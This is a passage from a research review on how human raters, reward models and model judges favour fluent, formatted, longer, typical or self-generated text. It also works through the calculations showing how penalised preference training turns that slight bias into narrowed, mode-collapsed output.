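| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically significant. The reward models already matched people's preferences on structure, so further training could only make the match worse. The method trains reward models to penalise a feature without teaching them when it is appropriate, and penalising one feature may lead a model to favour another. GPT-4o wrote both the new training pairs and the test pairs from similar instructions. The reward models may therefore have partly learned to detect how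 GPT-4o adds jargon, which would help less with jargon from other sources.

### Formatting and confident tone

Lists, headings and bold type are the best candidates for fluency effects, because they show readers where to look. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French website for comparing AI models. They used a Bradley–Terry model that controlled for which AI model wrote each answer, the answer's length and several measures of wording. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%.

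Zilinskas and colleagues point to a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. If bold type also helps people understand an answer, preferring it is a fluency effect but not a bias. Bold made less difference in conversations with more than one question (3.1% higher odds) than in those with a single question (15.8%). Voters in longer conversations have more to judge by, but they also chose to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

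The same votes give little sign that people prefer easy prose in general. Readability formulas added almost nothing to the predictions. Answers with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, although repeated words should be easier to process. In an earlier version of the analysis, a measure of how predictable each answer was to a French language model added nothing beyond length and readability. That is some evidence against typicality bias in these votes, but Zilinskas and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on the newer data and warn that the result may not carry over. Readability formulas are also crude, because they count things like the length of words and sentences and can't distinguish a stock phrase from an unusual one.

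People preferred the more structured response in nine in ten of the rewritten pairs, whereas Soumik found only a 57% preference for markdown when the content was the same. GPT-4o may have reorganised the content when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked it for more structure. How they produced the less structured versions is also unclear, because the instruction they printed for this step is the one for removing flattery, probably through a copying error.

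Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment that randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the words the same. It would be useful to add a third version with randomly chosen words in bold, which would look as carefully prepared as the properly formatted version but be no easier to read than the unformatted one. If people liked it as much as the properly formatted version, they would be rewarding the appearance of care rather than ease of reading.

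Confident wording is harder to classify because it is often easier to read and also suggests that the writer knows the subject. "Leap years keep the calendar in line with the seasons" is shorter and plainer than the same sentence with three qualifications, so it takes less effort to read. The impression of knowledge may be why assertive answers strike people as more accurate. "This is certainly because" and "This is probably because" take almost the same effort to read, so any preference between them would come from the confidence itself.

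Termignon and colleagues suggest that ease could also affect votes on compar:IA through response speed, because people may see a model that replies quickly as more fluent. They did not measure this, but delaying some answers at random would be a simple test.

### Length as content and as a sign of effort

People often prefer longer answers in ordinary comparisons, although they rejected most of the padded ones in the rewriting experiment. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, in which people scored several models' answers to the same prompt. Of the 12 text features measured, length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in a set of medical comparisons were also longer,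 even when they were no better on qualities that matter for safety.

Longer answers take more work to read, so ease of reading is unlikely to explain why people prefer them. A better explanation is that longer answers often contain more of what people want. Half the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Chen and colleagues detected these requests with automatic rules that missed most of them, so the true figures are higher. Length also made less difference to the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations.

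In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated length from content by giving 30 people pairs of image descriptions. Some descriptions added details, such as which games console three girls were playing on. Others were about as long but only restated the original in more words. People preferred the detailed descriptions, and neither readability nor word frequency predicted their choices. This fits the rejection of padding in the rewriting experiment.

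Length may also influence experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a model had written to different standards. The better document was almost always longer. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The rate at which lawyers chose the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

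Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length by assuming that this reversal changed only length. If quality adds Q points to an even 50% and length adds L, then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. By this estimate, length accounted for about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage. But the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, in which case L includes some real quality.

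In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better document about as often when it was longer by the smallest margin (64.0%) as when it was longer by the largest (65.7%). They may have noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was. This would fit the idea that length is a sign of effort or thoroughness, but the evidence is weak because the documents also differed in quality.

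*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of written and spoken answers. Longer answers received higher ratings in both forms, but the effect was about 28% smaller in audio (regression coefficients of 3.5 for audio and 4.9 for text). Listeners can't see at a glance how long an answer is, so the visual impression of length can't fully explain the preference. It could explain part of it, since the effect was larger in text, but the difference between the two forms was only just statistically significant.

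Researchers could tell raters that each answer's word count had been set in advance as part of the study, so length would no longer be a sign of effort. If raters still preferred longer answers, that preference would more likely come from the content.

More analysis of existing votes could not easily replace either experiment, because style features tend to occur together. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adding length and wording to their model cut the estimate for bold from 20.4% to 11.0% on the same votes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, features such as length have weak effects on their own but matter more in combination.

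### Jargon and vagueness

Answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the Skywork training data, but people rejected them in about four out of five rewritten pairs. In ordinary data, answers with technical terms may also be more precise or come from better models. Rewriting removed most of these differences, and people then preferred plain words, as Oppenheimer's readers did. The reward models may have learned to score jargon highly because it often accompanied better answers, even if no rater liked the jargon itself.

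Some raters may still take jargon as a sign of expertise. If so, jargon should impress non-specialists, who cannot judge the content. If ease of reading matters more, jargon should put non-specialists off and bother specialists less, because specialists read the terms without effort. The results for the rewritten pairs favour the fluency explanation, assuming that most of the participants were not specialists. However, the questions came from a general chatbot website, and people may expect technical language in a medical or legal answer.

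Vagueness is different because a vague answer can be very easy to read. "Leap years play an important role in keeping our calendar accurate" is a smooth, familiar sentence that explains almost nothing. A rater who doesn't know what is missing might prefer it to a specific answer with numbers they have to follow. Bharadwaj and colleagues could not test this because their judges for vagueness were experts who also knew the purpose of the study. Kapur and colleagues' participants were not experts, but they had the picture in front of them and could see what a description left out.

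A better test would ask non-specialists to choose between vague and specific answers, and have half of them first use the answers to solve a problem, such as working out whether 2100 is a leap year. If the vague answers did well only among people who had not tried to use them, those people were probably mistaking how easy the answers were to read for how much information they contained.

### Flattery and agreement

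Praise such as "What a thoughtful question!" adds words without making the rest easier to understand, so people who like it probably just like praise. Agreement, however, repeats a claim the user already believes, which may seem true partly because it is familiar. Bharadwaj and colleagues combined agreement with familiar wording in their flattering versions by instructing GPT-4o to validate the user's view and mirror their language.

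People's even split on these pairs probably understates the appeal of flattery. The researchers generated the opinions in the questions, such as the claim that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Participants therefore read flattery aimed at somebody else, whereas people on websites such as compar:IA vote on answers to their own questions. Many participants may also have disagreed with the opinion. The study's three model judges nevertheless chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

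To separate agreement from familiarity, researchers could first ask people for their opinions and then show them two answers that make the same claim. One would say "You're right that modern art takes less skill", and the other would state the claim without mentioning the reader. If familiarity explains the preference, both answers should do better with people who share the opinion than with people who don't. If people want the model to side with them, the first answer should also do better than the second among those who share the opinion.

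### Dialect

Dialect can make the same sentence easy for one rater to read and hard for another. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They used rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts, with their preferred and rejected answers, into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

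All 17 reward models predicted the preference labels less accurately in AAL, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the iPhone example, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in mainstream English but to an answer that revealed the PIN in AAL. Every reward model also scored the AAL answers 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than the mainstream versions, even when the prompt was in AAL.

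These comparisons change a text's form while largely keeping its meaning, as a test of familiarity should. But the translations may have seemed unnatural as well as unfamiliar. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated similar translations only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly from Twitter. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine to the AAL versions, and two showed no clear difference. Short posts without a prompt are unlike the texts reward models normally score, so these results are also inconclusive.

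Mire and colleagues show that AAL is rare in preference datasets, which could explain the lower accuracy even if no rater marked AAL down. Raters may also mark it down, either because they find it harder to read or because they are prejudiced against its speakers. But familiarity alone doesn't guarantee a high rating. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

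An experiment could have speakers of African American Language (AAL) write each answer in both AAL and mainstream English, then ask AAL speakers and non-speakers to choose between the two versions and record how long each person takes to read them. If the preference comes from ease of reading, each group should favour the version it reads faster. If both groups preferred mainstream English, including people who read AAL just as quickly, the more likely reason would be prejudice or how they expect a chatbot to sound.

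## Familiarity preferences that come from the model and not from the rater

A reward model can penalise an unfamiliar dialect even if no rater did. Developers build it from a language model trained on far more of some kinds of English than others, so it starts with what that model learned from predicting text, including which wording is common. If some of this still affects its scores, the reward model will score a commonly worded answer, such as the stock explanation of leap years, above a less familiar one even when raters had no preference between them.

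### Common words score higher

In 2025 Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then tested whether more frequent English words scored higher.

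| Prompt | Models that scored frequent words significantly higher | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Controlling for sentiment matters because favourable words tend to be common, as Zajonc found, and they are sensible answers to "best". The control removes most of the effect for that prompt. Sensible answers to "worst" are unfavourable words, so sentiment can't easily explain why frequent words score higher, and the effect appears in one more model after the control. The "worst" row is therefore the best evidence of a frequency effect, although the counts don't show how large the effect is. There are also exceptions. One model gave "felicity" a higher score than "love" in lower case, and put "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the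 top of its vocabulary.

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect because in both cases, things that appear more often get better ratings. They found it surprising in a reward model, whose scores are supposed to reflect qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They suggest that the reward model inherits a preference for common tokens from its base model, but they did not test this. The preference could also come from raters who favored answers with common words, and some common words may simply be better answers. The result also comes from one-word answers, so it may not apply to longer ones, such as an explanation of leap years, in which nearly every word is common.

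### The same labels on different base models

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), shows that some kind of leakage does happen. It starts from an odd earlier result. Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "freedom".

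A more systematic test used published word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency (words such as "success" and "freedom") and communion ("love", "family"). Across the ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The same split appeared in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma base models gave these words, before any preference training.

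They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third or so of training, then stopped changing before it closed. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. A pair of reward models from other developers kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

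Because the labels were identical, the raters cannot have caused these differences. However, the design can detect only differences between Llama and Gemma. If both base models favour common words equally, both reward models may inherit that preference and the comparison will show no gap. The experiment therefore makes the leakage explanation for word frequency more plausible but does not measure the effect. Christian and colleagues also started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been trained as assistants, so some of what their reward models inherited may have come from earlier raters.

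Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a similar effect in whole answers. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured how predictable each was to ten language models. For each language model, they calculated how much more predictable each answer was to it than to the other nine, and correlated this difference with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

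Some of these correlations were negative, so reward models penalised some language models' styles and rewarded others. This differs from favouring text that people know well. Fein and colleagues subtracted what the ten models had in common, which removed most of what makes a phrase stock and kept what makes an answer sound like Llama or Qwen.

### Model judges and text they find predictable

A model's own preferences can also get into the training data through model judges, because developers often use their choices as labels. An early concern was that judges might favour their own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate, but there was too little data to establish that this was a bias.

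Wataoka and colleagues measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers against the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Part of this gap might not be bias. GPT-4 had won 88% of these votes, so some of its losses were probably poor choices by voters, and GPT-4 was right to disagree with them.

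Their explanation for self-preference is that a judge favours text it finds predictable, and its own answers are predictable to it. To test this, they sorted pairs by how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other, then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in predictability, most judges chose the more predictable answer about equally often in both groups, so authorship itself seemed to have little effect. The test did not include GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference.

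Later work supports part of this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. They measured favouritism by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen answers received 7.6 points more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges, Yi answers also gained 7.6 points from the Yi judge, and the average across the four families was 6.7. By the simpler measure of whether a judge rates its own family's answers above other answers, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi did not favour its own at all, but this was mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

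Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to it, by 0.69 nats per token, which makes a typical token about twice as probable. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as the share that predictability causes, since whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge may also lead the judge to prefer it for other reasons. Controlling for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the estimated favouritism, which rose slightly from 0.370 to 0.382. But this is only a rough check on whether answer quality explains the favouritism, because the two people who gave the verdicts agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

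Predictability explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other was in Chinese than when both were in English.

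Model judges also favour their own work on tasks with a right answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Eight of the 12 were significantly more likely to wrongly predict a pass for their own failing code than for failing code from unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20 to 1, but it judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so the ratio is based on a small number of mistakes. Merit can't explain the preference, since the code had failed. Familiar wording is one possible cause. Another is that a model that misunderstood the task when writing the code misunderstands it in the same way when judging.

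Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. Each model chose 20 elements, 30 times over, then rated its own and the others' selections without knowing who had made them. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had recognisable habits. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. After the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied, self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

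This fits the idea that self-preference depends on familiar wording, since every model chose from the same sentences. It counts against the broader idea that judges favour any choice they would have made themselves. Chae and colleagues also found that telling a judge a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the average rating by about 0.4 points, whether or not the claim was true.

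### Following a judge through its training

Studies of fully trained judge models cannot show when a preference for predictable text arose. It should grow during preference training if it comes from the preference labels, and be present beforehand if it comes from the base model.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. OLMo-2 has a base model, a version trained on example answers, one trained on preferences with DPO, and a final version rewarded for correct answers to checkable problems. Zephyr has only the first three. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed each judge two stories, labeled A and B, and measured the probabilities it gave those letters as the next token, averaging over both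 orders. They didn't ask for a written verdict because base models can't reliably follow instructions.

The table shows how surprising each stage's stories were to the other family's base model. The last column shows how much the judge's probability of calling a story "better" rose when the story was as long as its rival but one nat per token more predictable.

| Model | Surprise of its stories | Lean towards the more predictable story (points per nat, 95% interval) |
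|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats per token | 5.7 (1 to 12) |
| OLMo-2, example answers | 9.2% lower than base | 4.8 (−1 to 11) |
| OLMo-2, preferences | 7.0% lower | 6.4 (−3 to 16) |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | 6.9 (−3 to 18) |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats per token | −2.4 (−6 to 1) |
| Zephyr, example answers | 24.9% lower than base | −2.3 (−8 to 2) |
| Zephyr, preferences | 24.0% lower | −7.6 (−20 to 3) |

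Training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed their judging. Nearly all the change in the writing came from training on example answers, before the models had seen any preference labels. DPO made each family's stories more familiar to that family's own trained model, but not to the outside model. Among the judges, only the OLMo-2 base model showed a familiarity preference clearly different from zero. This is a weak hint that the preference comes from predicting text, because Zephyr's base model showed no such preference.

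The study was small enough to miss a moderate change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated a one-sided 95% upper limit on how far training could have increased each judge's lean. The highest limit was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with unusually wide differences in predictability. Five points would not be trivial, since the more typical answer in HelpSteer beat an even split by only about seven points. Each judge had only seven billion parameters, and the results come from only ten story prompts.

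Training had clearer effects on other habits. When asked which story was "more creative", both base models preferred a real story to the same words in random order, but no trained model did so reliably. The Zephyr model trained on example answers chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which story was "better", every model preferred the real one. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this Zephyr model treated "creative" as "unusual", which is the opposite of a preference for typical text.

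### Less predictable stories that broke

The two stories in each pair came from models at different stages of training, and models at later stages write more predictably. A judge that favored later models' stories for some other reason would therefore appear to favor predictability. When the researchers controlled for stage, some of OLMo-2's preferences about predictability reversed, so the data can't establish whether trained judges favor more or less predictable stories.

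A cleaner test needs stories by one writer that differ in predictability but are equally good. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of producing them with the final Zephyr model. They decided in advance that every story meant to be less predictable had to score at least 3 on a five-point scale for coherence, completeness and fit to the prompt, and that the median had to be at least 4. Both rated samples without knowing which story was which.

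| Method | Change in surprise (nats per token) | Ratings of the stories meant to be less predictable | Ratings of the stories paired with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a response with a probability under 10% | −0.03, no clear change | Not rated | Not rated |
| Choose words more randomly | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Pick out the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories | +0.18 | 1, 2, 4, 4.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 4 |

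Asking for an improbable story produced melodrama about apocalypses and hidden rooms that was no harder for another model to predict. Choosing words more randomly made the stories less predictable, but one of them contradicted itself about whether a river still existed. Selecting unusual stories worked better in some cases, and the raters judged one of these better and more creative than the story it was paired with. Two others had breaks in logic, so this method also failed the standard.

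The raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. A judge that did the same might only be detecting broken stories, so the researchers did not run the judges on these pairs. The sample is tiny, and half the pairs were deliberately extreme, but the result supports the suspicion about HelpSteer that the less predictable of two model answers is often the one with a mistake in it. Stories by skilled human writers would be better material for this test than stories a small model produces by chance.

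### Typical images

In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger tested programs that score how well an image matches a description, using pairs of images designed so that the more typical one is wrong. One description calls for an animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. The table gives the share of 900 such pairs in which people and programs preferred the correct image.

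| Evaluator | Animals | Demographic groups | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human judges | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| CLIPScore, which compares image and text directly | 25% | 28% | 32% |

A preference for the typical explains only part of the gap between people and programs. A program that could not count branches and had no other preference would choose correctly about half the time. GPT-5 scores close to that, so it may fail mostly because it misses the detail. (Ties also counted as failures, which lowers the scores.) CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse than guessing, which suggests that being typical raised an image's score.

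CLIPScore is more useful for tracing the source of the bias because its training used no preference labels, so a bias towards typical images can arise without raters. PickScore is harder to interpret because its raters chose the images they preferred, whereas the people in this study judged only which image matched the description. The same person might correctly pick the cockroach as the better match and still like the cat more.

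Training can reduce this bias. After training on 12,000 pairs of this kind, a new scoring program chose the correct image over the typical but wrong one in 91% to 98% of cases. But this evidently did not teach it to judge as people do, since its agreement with individual human choices remained low, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Dividing a bias between rater and model

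People scored the HelpSteer answers before any reward model existed, so no reward model can have caused the preference for typical answers that Zhang and colleagues found there. The frequency effect was measured in the ten reward models themselves, so it could have come from raters, base models or both. Model judges are another source in datasets such as UltraFeedback and Skywork, where a reward model can match its labels perfectly and still not reflect a human preference.

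The simplest check for a reward model trained only on human labels is to compare its preferences with its raters' on the same new pairs, as Wataoka and colleagues did with judges. Suppose raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 55% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model scores the familiar answer 0.4 higher on average, the raters' preference accounts for only half of that difference. This comparison requires scores on the right scale, so researchers would also need to check that raters normally choose the higher-scored answer 60% of the time when the scores differ by 0.4.

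The extra 0.2 may not all come from the base model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can turn slight imbalances in their labels into strong preferences, and this comparison can't show how much of the 0.2 comes from that effect and how much from the base model.

Christian and colleagues (2026) changed the base model while keeping the labels the same. This method can reveal preferences that reward models inherit from their base models, but it misses any that the base models share. To measure those shared preferences, researchers could keep the base model and replace the labels. They could train a reward model on questions with checkable answers, using pairs balanced so that the more predictable answer is right half the time. These labels would give the reward model no reason to favour familiar text. If it still favoured familiar wording in new pairs of equal merit, the preference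 would have to come from the base model or the training method.

Suppose this lean were 0.1, and the same base model trained on raters' labels had a lean of 0.4. The raters' labels would account for the other 0.3, but only for this base model, because a model that already represents familiarity clearly may learn a slight preference in the labels more easily than another would. With a different base model, the same two experiments might give leans of 0.1 and 0.2.

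Developers could also train reward models on increasing amounts of the same data and measure how much of the preference for familiar text fades. More labels from the same raters should weaken a preference inherited from the base model, as they did for agency and communion words, while measuring the raters' own preference more exactly. Whatever fades therefore probably came from the base model, but the rest is harder to attribute because some inherited differences persisted even after hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

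## How a small preference for the typical narrows a model's output

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which someone asks an assistant five times for a joke about coffee and each time gets the one where the coffee "got mugged". This is mode collapse, and they argue that typicality bias is a major cause because training can turn a slight preference for familiar text in the scores into a much stronger one in the output. The argument applies whether the preference comes from the raters or from the reward model's base model.

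### How training sharpens a preference

Training rewards each answer with its score minus a penalty of β × (log p_trained − log p_start). If training went on until no further gain was possible, this total would have to be the same for every answer. Otherwise the model could gain by moving some probability from an answer with a lower total to one with a higher total. Setting the total equal to a constant and solving for the trained probability gives

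p_trained ∝ p_start × exp(score/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, divide each result by the sum of them all.

Zhang and colleagues then replace the score with true utility + α log p, taking p to be the starting model's probability as well. Since exp((α/β) × log p) is the same as p^(α/β), the bias adds α/β to the exponent of p:

p_trained ∝ p^γ × exp(true utility/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

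If there is no bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep the proportions they had before training. If α is positive, γ is above 1 and training shifts probability toward the answers that were already more probable. For example, if one answer starts out twice as probable as another that is just as good, a γ of 3 makes it eight times as probable. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, has a similar effect.

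Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a tie-breaker. A large enough difference in true utility can outweigh it, so it matters less for a question with one right answer. A request for a joke or a story has many answers of about equal merit, and typicality determines the choice among them.

### Four equally good jokes

Suppose a model initially tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let α be 0.57, one of the estimates from HelpSteer, and let β be 0.1. Then γ = 1 + 0.57/0.1 = 6.7. Raising each probability to the power 6.7 and rescaling gives the first joke a probability of about 87%, the second 13% and the third less than 1%. Two people who asked for a joke would hear the same one 77% of the time, up from 30% before training.

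The fourth joke could still match the first if it were better. Without typicality bias, it would need an advantage of only 0.14 in true utility, enough for 53% of raters to prefer it. With the bias, it would need an advantage of 0.93, enough for 72% to prefer it if they judged on merit alone.

The result depends heavily on β. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.57), γ would be 2 and the first joke would rise only to 53%.

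*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that training with this penalty never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the starting model could produce it. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only in the narrow sense that those answers remain possible. The model would still tell the fourth joke only about once in 12,000 requests.

### Whole texts and averages

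The 87% comes from applying α to the log-likelihood of whole texts, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages. If all the answers are T tokens long, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βT), which is about 1.29 for 20-token jokes. Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it uses their estimate in its original units.

| | Before training | α applied to the whole text (γ = 6.7) | α applied to the average over 20 tokens (γ ≈ 1.29) |
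|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 40% | 86.6% | 44.1% |
| Second joke | 30% | 12.6% | 30.4% |
| Third joke | 20% | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Fourth joke | 10% | 0.01% | 7.4% |
| Chance that two requests get the same joke | 30% | 77% | 32% |

Longer answers make the exponent smaller still. At 100 tokens it is 1.06, and the first answer rises only from 40% to 41%.

This does not rule out mode collapse, because the four jokes hardly differ in typicality. The first is four times as probable as the last, but over 20 tokens that is a difference of only 0.07 nats per token, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.62 in the matched HelpSteer pairs.

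Suppose instead that a model tells one stock joke half the time and spreads the other half over about 240,000 unusual jokes, which are equally long and equally good but 0.62 nats per token less predictable. The bias then raises the stock joke's score by about 0.35 relative to each of the others. Dividing by β gives 3.5, so training multiplies the stock joke's odds by e^3.5, or about 33, and its share rises from 50% to 97%. A bias towards predictable wording can therefore still cause severe narrowing when one predictable answer competes with a great many unpredictable ones. The regressions do not test whether real answers are spread out like this.

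The derivation also uses the same p for two models. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model, but the penalty usually refers to a version already trained on example answers. If the two models' most likely answers differ, the bias pulls towards the base model's, and the result is no longer a simple power of one probability. The bias could even add variety if the example answers had trained the model to overuse something that is unlikely under the base model.

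### Narrowing without a typicality bias

The same formula predicts that any consistent preference will narrow a model's output. If 60% of raters prefer one of two jokes because it is funnier, its score is about 0.4 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the model producing that joke rather than the other by e^4, or about 55.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this narrowing is a general property of penalised training. With a weak penalty, small differences in score become very large differences in probability. When scores are equal, training leaves rare answers as rare as they were. When the researchers changed the rewards so that training aimed to make all high-quality answers likely, their models' output became better and more varied. This is good evidence that the training objective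 contributes to narrowing, whatever the raters prefer.

Real training can also narrow output more than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that programs trained by reinforcement learning often settle on a few solutions even when many others would earn the same or nearly the same reward. At the theoretical optimum, solutions with equal rewards would keep their original proportions relative to one another.

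### Learning from example answers

Much of the narrowing happens before a model learns from any preference labels. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt with each copy and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaging over 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

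| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preferences (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss came while it was learning from example answers written by only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mixture and lost more during preference training. But it started from the Think version after that version had learned from examples, so its 38% combines an earlier loss with a partial recovery. Its preference data also included choices by GPT models, so the 23% does not measure the effect of human raters' labels.

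Zhang and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. They measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3 models, which are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total loss therefore came before preference training, although DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety. This fits the finding in the previous section that models' stories became more predictable mainly when they learned from examples.

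Preference labels may still have contributed indirectly. When models write the example answers, they may already have been trained on preference labels, and the new model can pick up their tendencies. This influence would be hard to detect by looking only at the new model's training stages.

Some variety also disappears because the model makes fewer mistakes, which is no loss to users. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by looking only at correct answers. Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, but 57% to 64% remained on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. Stories can't be filtered this way because they have no correct answer. The Think and Instruct versions lost about 63% of their variety in stories, yet a model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all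 its variety, but the judge chose its stories only about half the time.

Learning from examples does not always narrow output. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers from the same model matched and how often two people's answers did. On opinion surveys, answers from three of the four assistants matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. But on programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote more varied code than human programmers. Some of that extra variety may be mistakes, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

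Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models on more human answers. After roughly 3,000 examples, every model's typical variety on surveys was within 10% of the human level. The models that had been too varied on programming problems also moved towards the human level. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from it. One Qwen model began close to the human level on a US survey, but its answers came to match each other more than twice as often as people's did before it recovered. The range and amount of example data therefore seem to matter more than the method.

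### The format of the request

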